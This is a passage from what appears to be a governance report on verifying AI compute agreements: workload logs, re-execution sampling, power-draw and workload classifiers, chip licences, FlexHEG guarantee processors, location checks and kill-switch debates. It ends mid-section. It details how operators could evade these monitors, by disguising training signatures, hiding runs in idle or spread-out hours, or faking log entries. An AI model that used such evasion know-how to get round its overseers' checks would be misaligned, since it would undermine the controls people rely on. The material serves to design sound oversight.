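Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip performs per day, T is the length of the period in days, C is the number of chips the company owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

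Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and carries out a forbidden run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit assumes 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, so the run needs about 3,640 chip-days. That is 0.12 percent of the three million chip-days the company has in a 30-day period. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one in those 30 days. Inspectors would need to examine about 2,000 chips a month, or 24,300 a year, to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, they would need to examine only 771 a year.

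Shavit assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Under these assumptions, there would be about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector managed 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee holds for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation.

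Shavit's firmware cannot reliably distinguish a training run from other work, such as a climate simulation, and Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until somebody finds a way to do so. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme requires. These gaps are a large part of why later researchers moved the evidence out of the chip.

### How inspectors would check the log

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the later approach "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors confirm that the register is correct. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

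The operator first sends the inspectors the hashes for each job, soon after it ends. The inspectors then add up the chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the log has to account for all of them. It might list 6.1 million for serving customers, 0.5 million for approved training and scientific work, and 0.6 million for chips that were idle or under repair. Since the inspectors have counted the chips themselves, the operator can't simply leave some out of the log.

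A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, so the 0.6 million chip-hours reported as idle would be enough for two such runs. Nobody can check an idle hour by rerunning it, but a chip draws much more power when training than when idle, so a power meter can help show whether it was in use. The declared jobs could also have finished sooner than the log states, leaving time for undeclared work, so Baker and colleagues want better methods for estimating how long a given job should take on a given cluster.

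Once the totals agree, the inspectors choose entries at random and rerun those jobs or short pieces of them. For a training run, they can start from one checkpoint and check whether the declared code and data produce the next. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run.

The re-execution has to run on isolated machines that cannot leak the model or the data, and both sides have to trust the result. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order" between rival governments. The governments could instead each supply their own machines and compare the results. A machine that receives the inputs but not the expected answer cannot pass by repeating that answer.

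### How many checks are enough

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site completes a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP and covers it with false entries. The run takes up 278,000 of the 7.2 million chip-hours, or 3.9 percent. If the inspectors pick one chip-hour at random, they have a 96.1 percent chance of missing the run. If they pick n chip-hours, the chance of missing it every time is 0.961^n. They want this to be at most 5 percent:

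**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0386) ≈ 76.1**

So 77 checks will find the run with 95 percent probability, as long as the inspectors recognise every false entry they draw.

| Hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's month | Checks for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 278,000 | 3.9% | 77 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 27,800 | 0.39% | 775 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,780 | 0.039% | about 7,800 |

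The checks would take a modest amount of computing. One server with eight H100s could do 77 one-chip-hour checks in less than ten hours. The 7,800 checks needed to find a run of 10^22 FLOP would take nearly three times as much computing as the run, but that is still only 0.1 percent of the site's capacity. In practice the checks would take more computing than this, because a chip in a training cluster depends on results from the others and inspectors can't always re-run one chip's share by itself.

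The assumption that they recognise every false entry matters more. If they recognised only half, they would need 154 checks to find the 10^24 run. If they could recognise none, for example because the fake jobs produced the declared results when rerun, no number of checks would help. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to deceive a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

An owner with several sites could also spread the run across them. If ten sites each did a tenth of it, 77 checks at one site would have only a 26 percent chance of finding it, while 77 checks at each of the ten would bring the overall chance back to about 95 percent. Shavit raises the same concern about companies that pool their chips, and suggests that an international inspectorate treat them as a single owner.

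The checks also come too late to stop the job. A 10,000-chip site could complete the hidden run in little more than a day, so a monthly audit could find it weeks after the model was finished. The risk of being caught may still deter a company that fears punishment.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can affect the outcome. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips perform enormous numbers of such additions, in an order that can depend on how many requests they process together, how many chips share the work and which software version they use. When a model writes text, a tiny difference can change one word, and everything after it may then differ.

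An operator can avoid much of this variation by using software that always adds in the same order and by logging whatever affects that order, such as the number of requests in each batch. A re-run can then match exactly, though the job may run more slowly. Without such software, inspectors have to accept results that are close enough. For text, they can give the model the logged answer one word at a time and check whether it assigns each word a high probability, without generating the whole answer again.

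If inspectors tolerate larger differences between a re-run and the record, more false entries pass and they have to check more entries. They also risk accusing honest operators if the tolerance is too strict. Before relying on re-execution, inspectors would need to measure how often honest jobs fail the test on each site's hardware and software.

### How much a power meter leaves open

Every operation uses energy, so it seems that the electricity bill should limit how much hidden work is possible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight this limit is and found it loose. The energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Leaving aside whether the chips have time for the extra work, the bound is:

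**hidden work ÷ capacity ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + overhead**

In this formula, h is the share of the site's capacity that the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy used by a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest amount used by a hidden one. The overhead term covers uncertainty about the energy used for cooling and idling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declared work fills half the site, its operations use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy each, and hidden operations use 0.8. Ignoring overhead, the hidden work could amount to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter of the site's capacity, and the total energy would still fall within the range expected for the declared work alone.

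Kimpson and his co-authors measured the real ranges on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. This upper bound can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work at the voltage and clock speed the inspectors had observed.

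Even 0.059 is a lot of computation at a large site. At their 8-bit peak, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the A100 result also applied to H100s, 5.9 percent of that would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a single run. Total energy can therefore support the other checks but cannot replace them.

### Telling training from inference

The pattern of power draw over time is more informative than the total. When a model answers a question, it runs one forward pass through the network for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update of the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update makes training easiest to recognise, because the chip mostly waits for memory during this step and draws less power. In a large cluster, the chips also alternate between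 calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the whole building's power draw rise and fall.

Early work on classifying workloads assumed that nobody was trying to disguise them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on data from computing clusters were 95 percent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, but warns that this may not hold for the largest training runs. Ansari identifies the data as the MIT Supercloud Dataset and adds that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making classifiers resistant to deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem.

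Four studies from 2026 tested ways of disguising training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine chip counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work (17 language models and 25 other workloads) and 680 of disguised training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of an entire facility. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded one H200 for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model.

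| Study | Operator not hiding | Operator hiding training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 97.6% accuracy on unfamiliar workloads | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% if the evader had studied an earlier classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs within a day |
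| Kimpson | All ordinary training detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

Each result in the right-hand column still depends on an assumption. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't forge the counters, which today's chips do not guarantee. Their results therefore apply most directly to a cloud company that monitors its customers. The probes that measure electric current avoid this problem but need a secure place next to each chip. The facility meter needs only two readings a second and could be outside the server room, but its results come from a model of a data centre, not a test in a real one.

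Unlike the others, Kimpson's method requires no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record the current while permitted jobs run on the operator's own chips, and a program raises an alarm whenever the current later looks different. The program took a median of three seconds to detect hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the method depends on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle chips out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would certainly notice. When the recording contained some training, hidden training could run without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to control what runs while they make the recording.

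False alarms limit how far anyone can rely on a classifier. A meter that classifies a site's activity every five minutes produces 288 results a day, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag an innocent site about three times daily. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many periods, and the 87 percent in the table is for a test designed to flag only about one innocent site in a thousand. Their detector also responds to anything with a training-like rhythm, which can include large batches of inference. It would respond to permitted training as well, so it could not distinguish an approved run of 10^23 FLOP from a forbidden one.

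Classification is better suited to choosing which entries to re-run than to proving a violation. It also makes cheating take more time and computing. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In a small experiment, the disguise that worked best against the facility meter needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. With that increase, the hidden 10^24 run would take about 536,000 chip-hours instead of 278,000, and the inspectors would need 39 random checks to find it instead of 77.

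### Why reinforcement learning is harder to classify

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers use it to improve models at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The attempts are inference and can take up most of the computing. The weight updates, which reveal that the job is training, may be short and far apart.

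An honest reinforcement-learning job can therefore look like the disguises in these experiments. Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with two to 20 times as much inference, and also tested models that kept learning while they answered. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads recognised 52 to 60 percent of these cases. After the researchers trained it on other disguises, it recognised 87 to 100 percent. These results are encouraging, but a company could generate the attempts on one large group of chips and update the weights on a smaller one. The large group would then run only inference, and its power draw might be no different from that of chips serving customers.

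The log can help where the power signal does not. If each entry includes a hash of the model's weights, inspectors can see that a supposedly finished model keeps changing. A network tap could record the new weights arriving. Shavit's transcripts would also show how much of a run used reinforcement learning. But inspectors have to look at the jobs together, because entries that described the attempts as inference would be accurate.

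Governments would also have to decide what counts toward a training limit. Suppose a job uses 10^24 FLOP in total, 90 percent of it for generating attempts. If the rule counts everything, the job is at the MIRI draft's ceiling. If it counts only the weight updates, the job comes to 10^23 FLOP, which needs approval but is not forbidden. Counting everything seems better, since the model learns from the attempts and would be weaker without them, but inspectors would then have to work out which inference served training and which served customers.

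### Trade secrets and users' conversations

A complete log would be extremely valuable to a competitor or a spy because it would lead them to the model's weights, the training data, the methods a company spent years developing, and whatever users typed into its chatbot. A US company would be unlikely to accept the system if Chinese inspectors could read these files, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to accept it if US inspectors could.

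The main protection is that the files stay in the building and inspectors receive only hashes. The operator should add a secret random number to each file before hashing it, because otherwise somebody who suspects that a user typed a particular short sentence could hash that sentence and look for a match. The re-runs would take place on isolated machines inside the facility, and only an agreed result, such as "match" or "no match", would leave. The operator could receive a copy of everything the inspectors' equipment transmits, to check that it contains nothing else.

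A zero-knowledge proof would give stronger protection. This cryptographic method lets the operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the model or the data. Shavit rejected such methods in 2023 because they were too inefficient for the largest models.

Counters and power meters do not read any files, but detailed recordings from them are still sensitive and should probably stay on site as well. Rahman and Tajdari emphasise that their classifier never has access to weights, data or code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered the design and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided work among its parts. This risk is an argument for the facility meter, because two readings a second for a whole building contain far less information than millions a second from a single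 chip.

Hashing does not remove the risk to users' privacy, because the operator still has to keep their questions and the model's answers until inspectors can no longer ask for them, even if it has promised to delete conversations sooner. One chip-hour of inference can include a great many conversations. Software could do the comparison without anyone reading them, but a thief or a court could still obtain the stored copies. A shorter inspection period would reduce this risk but give inspectors less time to investigate.

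Baker and colleagues also want to limit the system to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips in use for months. That would exempt most companies and universities. The MIRI draft sets a far lower threshold, so the university with 400 chips would have its jobs logged.

A mismatch could mean fraud, a software fault or a rounding error. To find out which, inspectors would have to see more of the job than they would normally be allowed to. An operator with an innocent fault would then have to choose between disclosing part of a secret model and looking guilty. The two sides would need to agree in advance how much inspectors may see at each stage of an investigation, and how many unexplained mismatches to accept before starting one.

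## Blocking a job the owner is not allowed to run

A workload log can help inspectors discover a forbidden training run, but it cannot stop one. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, a site with 10,000 chips reaches the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. To keep a run from passing the ceiling, someone has to refuse it at the start or interrupt it within those 28 hours.

The table lists six ways to block a job the owner is not allowed to run, ordered from most to least reliant on the owner's cooperation.

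| Means | What triggers it | Who holds the key | Cost of a false alarm | Possible with today's chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler refusal | A job exceeds its limit or lacks approval | The cluster's administrator | The job waits or restarts | Yes |
| Account suspension | The cloud provider's decision, or a government order | The cloud provider | The customer loses all its jobs for a time | Yes |
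| Limits on links between chips | A chip tries to exchange data quickly with chips outside its group | Whoever sets the size of a group or approves its members | The job slows down or cannot start | Only with network equipment outside the chip |
| Expiring chip licence | The chip uses up its allowance | The licence issuer | The chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives | Perhaps, with new firmware from the chip maker |
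| Guarantee processor | A calculation would break a rule, or someone opens the enclosure | The parties that sign its rules | A blocked job or, after a false tampering alarm, a ruined chip | Not in full |
| Power cut | An order from inspectors or a government | Whoever controls the switch | Everything on the circuit stops | Yes |

### Schedulers and cloud accounts

Slurm's limit on a group's total chip-minutes can already serve as a crude cap on training. At the speed above, 10^24 FLOP takes about 16.7 million chip-minutes, so an administrator could set a research group's limit to that number. The administrator could also add a rule that rejects any large job without a regulator's signed approval. Mistakes are easy to correct, because the administrator can raise the limit and restart the job from its last checkpoint.

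However, the administrator usually works for the owner, so a company that wants to break the rule can raise the cap. The cap still helps a company that intends to comply, because it makes it harder for one employee to start a run that management has not approved.

A cloud provider can stop a customer's job without the customer's cooperation by suspending the account. Ansari rates this as deployable now, and providers already use it widely. A wrongful suspension does more damage than a rejected job, because the customer may lose every service it runs on the account. Suspension also has no effect on companies that run their own data centres, and a suspended customer can look for a provider in a country with weaker rules.

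### Limits on the links between chips

Limiting the speed of links between chips could make a large training run impractical without switching any chips off. Ansari describes a proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, to keep communication with chips outside an approved group below 1 gigabyte per second. The H100's links inside a server run at 900 gigabytes per second.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sketches how chips could apply such a limit themselves. Every chip would start with slow connections. Before opening fast links within a cluster, the chips would confirm with one another which of them belonged to it and check that their combined computing speed stayed below a threshold. The limit on traffic outside the cluster could be an average over several days, so the owner could load data quickly before a job and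 move the results out afterwards. A regulator could also exempt particular programs, such as a finished model that it considers safe.

Under such a limit, nobody has to judge in a hurry whether a particular run is legal. Small clusters could also be exempt from every other rule. But the limit restricts training speed rather than total training compute, so a group of 160 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks.

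No chips with such built-in limits exist, and Ansari rates them as speculative. Limits in the surrounding network equipment could come sooner but would depend more on the operator. Training methods that need less communication may be a bigger problem. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A limit that works today could therefore be too generous in a few years. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop the largest runs without harming other high-performance computing.

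### Licences that run out

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work at full speed only with a valid digital licence, a small signed file unrelated to an export licence. A meter on the chip counts its use, and when the chip has done the permitted amount of work, it slows or stops until the operator loads a new licence.

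The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature using a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, so the operator can't use it on another chip or load it twice. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the operator can deliver the licence by any route. Intel already uses a system of this kind, Intel On Demand, to sell licences that unlock certain features of its chips.

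It matters a great deal whether a licence expires after a period of time or after an amount of computation. Suppose all 10,000 chips at the site have seven-day licences:

**10,000 × 10^15 × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP**

The owner could complete the forbidden run about six times before having to renew the licence. A licence limited to 10^20 FLOP per chip would instead run out after 28 hours of continuous use, when the whole site had performed 10^24 FLOP.

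The same licence would allow too much computation at a larger site, since 100,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP with it. The issuer would have to reduce the allowance to 10^19 FLOP per chip, and busy chips would then need a new licence every 2.8 hours.

A meter that counts operations counts training and inference alike, so a site that only served customers would use up its licences as fast as one that trained models. Before each renewal, the issuer would have to check what the chips ran under the last licence, perhaps by re-running a sample of the logged jobs. Otherwise a forbidden training run could continue under the next licence.

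O'Gara and colleagues cite a proposal to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are relatively easy to track and harder to falsify. But the amount of useful work a chip does per cycle varies, so to guarantee a cap on FLOP, the issuer would have to assume that the chip always ran at peak speed. A legitimate job running at 50 percent utilisation would then stop after half the permitted computation.

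The issuer also has to decide what happens when a licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme in which chips drop to 1 percent of their performance. At that speed, 10,000 chips would still reach 10^24 FLOP in 116 days, which gives inspectors plenty of time to act but does not prevent the run. A complete stop would prevent it, but then a clerical error that delayed a licence would shut down every service on the chips.

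The most detailed design for a new chip would spread thousands of small security circuits across it, each controlling a piece of essential logic. When a circuit's allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops its piece of logic from working. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but no single protective shell would cover them all.

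### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence issuer depends on others to find out what a chip has computed. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put that check next to the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip's use and a secure enclosure that protects against tampering. The design would be open source, and authorised parties could update the rules after installation.

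#### The guarantee processor and the interlock

Petrie and Aarne (2025) work out the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The guarantee processor would be a small computer that checks the AI chip's work by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. Ideally, it would be fast enough to match one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity.

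If the owner only had to prove compliance, the guarantee processor would sign a certificate that the job had followed the rule. The owner could show the certificate to a regulator without revealing the model or the data.

Blocking a job also requires an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through on their way to the AI chip. The guarantee processor could read this traffic and stop it if a rule required it. Security would not depend on the inside of the AI chip, so chip makers would need to reveal less about their designs. The interlock could also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could decrypt it. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take roughly 3 percent of the chip's computing power.

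Petrie and Aarne think the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, is the most promising place for an interlock. Outside firms could build it, and Amazon already puts its own network cards in racks of Nvidia chips. But most traffic between chips in the same server or rack bypasses this card, so the guarantee processor would also have to read the chips' memory to check that work.

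#### Counting operations across thousands of chips

A rule such as "no training run above 10^24 FLOP" applies to a whole run, but each chip performs only a fraction of it. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each interlock counts the operations of its own chip. When that chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a list of how many operations each chip has contributed so far. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own list, and if both lists include the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

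Suppose chip A performs eight units of work and sends the result to chip B, which performs three more and sends it back. If the messages carried only a total, chip A would add the 11 units it received to its own eight and record 19. If they instead carried a list with a separate entry for each chip, the list would show eight for A and three for B, which gives the correct total of 11. A list covering a million chips would be only about 30 megabytes. If the next step would push the total over the limit, the guarantee processor could block it.

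The count is wrong if someone enters the results of earlier work as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect outside data, or that the system hold it back for months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, an owner that combined ten runs to reach 10^27 would need at least 30 months. The delay would slow but not stop a determined owner, and it would inconvenience honest developers who wanted to use fresh data.

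#### The enclosure

An owner has physical control of its chips, so the guarantee processor needs protection from the owner. If inspectors visit regularly, an enclosure that is visibly damaged when opened may be enough. An owner that no longer cares about being caught could open it anyway, so a stronger version would permanently ruin the chip before anyone could reach the guarantee processor, for example by sending a high voltage through the chip.

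The enclosures that IBM and Private Machines sell for small encryption processors have the highest US security rating. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat and because nobody can repair it inside a sealed box. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they don't know how much this would cost per chip.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate that seems small for one chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands. Suppose each enclosure wrongly detected tampering once in ten years. A site with 10,000 enclosures would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed an H100 at the 2025 price of about $31,000, the owner would lose about $31 million a year. The enclosures would have to be far more reliable before any company accepted chips that self-destruct.

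#### Changing the rules after installation

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties, such as four governments out of five, had signed them. Changing one number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing all the software. An update could also change who is allowed to sign the next one.

Owners might refuse to install stricter rules. To prevent this, the processor could require a new licence every three months, and the licence would state the oldest version of the rules still permitted. An owner could then ignore a new rule for three months at most. A shorter period would reduce this delay but make more work for operators.

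Owners would have reason to fear that the rules could only get stricter. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggested in 2024 that every chip could always return to a permanent basic set of rules, such as only a limit on cluster size. But if this basic version contained a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' consent.

### What exists today and what still has to be built

The H100 already has some of the necessary features. It counts its own operations, contains secret keys fixed during manufacture, and can check that Nvidia signed its firmware. It can therefore prove its identity and show which software it started with. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware could make existing chips require a periodic licence. Nvidia would probably have to help, since the chips accept only firmware it has signed. Such a licence could be secure enough against ordinary companies, but less so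 against a government with physical access to the chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs would need no new hardware, but they still require far too much computation to be practical for AI, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

The complete FlexHEG design needs new hardware. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. They estimated that a major independent project would cost $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. If the parts were easy to fit to existing systems, deployment could take two to four years.

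Building FlexHEG into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Early prototypes were much simpler than the full design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept that used standard components and cost less than $5,000 per unit, but it was not meant to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype measured a chip's power draw in fine detail, which is much easier than controlling its calculations. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

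A government that wanted to block training runs in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on administrators, cloud providers and inspectors with access to the power switches.

### Cutting the power

Cutting the power stops any chip, whatever its firmware. An operator can switch off a rack, and a government could order the electricity supplier to disconnect the building or could put the building's main switch under inspectors' control. Most data centres have backup generators, which could keep the chips running unless inspectors controlled those too.

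If the power is cut because of a false alarm, the owner can switch the chips on again, but it loses any work since the last checkpoint and the income the chips would have earned while they were off. Switching off only certain racks would do less damage, but the inspectors would have to know which ones were running the job.

They would also have little time to decide. The facility power meter that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated could take up to a day to detect disguised training. At a site with 10,000 chips, detection near the end of that day would leave about four hours before the run reached 10^24 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the run would finish in 2.8 hours. For the largest sites, a power switch would prevent a violation only if the run needed permission to start or the power were cut automatically.

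### What a location check can and cannot show

A location check measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a server in a known place. The server sends a message, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur that received this reply could rule out that the chip is in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away.

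The method gives only a maximum distance, and a congested network makes a chip seem farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country if the measurements cannot rule that out. An honest owner with a poor connection would then come under suspicion. The check also works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it elsewhere.

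Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s and estimates that updating the firmware might cost less than $1 million. It also cites an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But the demonstration ran on ordinary cloud servers, so existing equipment might be enough. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program can already help US government auditors find chips that have left their declared site.

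A location check does not show what a chip is computing. A chip in its declared building could pass the check while training a forbidden model, and a smuggled chip may be running a harmless job such as a weather forecast. A licence issuer could still use location to block chips by refusing to renew the licence of any chip whose location it could not confirm. This would also need a licence mechanism, which the proposed Chip Security Act does not require.

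### The dispute over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip gave outsiders hidden access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then objected more generally to backdoors and kill switches in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

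Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure. Hackers or a hostile state could look for a way to use it, and Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. He compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and that access made users trust it less.

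The security argument is strong, because a mechanism that can stop thousands of chips is a valuable target whoever controls it. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues required FlexHEG to resist attacks on this scale, but said that whether their design did so would depend on how well engineers protected the keys and sensors. The risk also varies by mechanism. A location check cannot stop a chip, and a mistake in a limit on cluster size would slow some jobs but leave each chip working.

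Reber's objection to secret access is weaker against FlexHEG, since anyone could inspect the design and the owner would know about it. But his objection to controls that the user can't override applies in full, because the mechanism is meant to take that choice away from the owner.

The parking-brake comparison fits expiring licences quite well, since an outsider has to keep renewing them. A limit on cluster size is more like the speed limiter that EU law requires in heavy lorries, because it restricts every owner in the same known way without anyone deciding from day to day who may use the chips.

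Nvidia contrasts kill switches with optional software that customers knowingly agree to use. The smaller foreign cloud companies that must now install Fleet Intelligence will know about it, but they have less choice than that description suggests.

Suspicion like China's could also hurt American chip sales, and Transformer reports a fear that buyers abroad would turn to suppliers such as Huawei if they believed the chips were spying on them. For this reason, Nvidia sees location tracking and kill switches as the same problem, even though tracking does not require the ability to shut a chip down. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many governments would not accept another country being able to disable their data centres.

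### Who would hold the keys

Publishing the design would not settle every suspicion. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that a weakness introduced at the design stage can be hard to find later, and cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think rival governments could design the system together and justify every choice to each other, which would make hidden flaws much harder to introduce.

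Two rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from about 5 percent to 10 percent. However, a single faulty or sabotaged processor would stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc build the only guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let the builder restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

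Sharing the signing keys among several governments makes it harder for one of them to impose a rule, but it can make it easier to stop the chips. Suppose five governments hold keys, and new rules and licence renewals both require four signatures. Any two governments can then stop the chips by refusing to sign renewals, because the other three can't keep the licences from expiring. If only two signatures were required, four governments would have to refuse before the chips stopped, but any two could change the rules.

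A sensible design would probably require many signatures for a new restriction but few for a renewal under the existing rules. Petrie and Aarne's update process allows different thresholds. The permanent basic rules would also help, because an owner could return to them if the governments stopped cooperating.

A company may fear its own government more than a foreign one. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and control could hinder legitimate business and restrict personal freedom. FlexHEG would reduce the surveillance risk, because the guarantee processor could apply the rules locally and would send nothing out without the owner's permission. Foreign key holders could also block a restriction that only one government wanted. But they could not stop that government from ordering the operator to switch off the power, and they would not protect the company if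 they all wanted the same restriction.

In April 2026, Ansari reported that no prototype existed for a system in which several parties must approve a training run before it can start. The open questions included who would choose the key holders and what would happen to a waiting job if one of them did not respond.

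## Whether owners could defeat these limits in court

A company that objected to monitoring, relocation or a training ban could sue in a US court on several grounds, and what it could win would depend on the ground it chose. No court has decided how any of these grounds applies to such limits on AI chips, so the arguments below about chips are drawn from cases about other things, including raisins, eagle feathers, coal mines and hotel registers.

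| Ground | What the owner would have to show | What a win would usually bring |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | Congress never gave the official this power | An order cancelling the measure |
| Unreasonable search or seizure | Inspectors acted without a warrant or a valid exception | An order stopping the inspections until the procedure changes |
| Compelled or restricted speech | The rule controls expression, and the government lacks a good enough reason | An order blocking that part of the rule |
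| Taking | The government appropriated the property, or restricted it so severely that the effect was the same | Payment, while the measure continues |

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that courts will not block a measure on this ground while the owner can still sue for payment. An owner with a good takings claim would therefore probably get money rather than permission to train. Congress might still choose a milder measure to avoid large payments.

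### Why a president could not act alone

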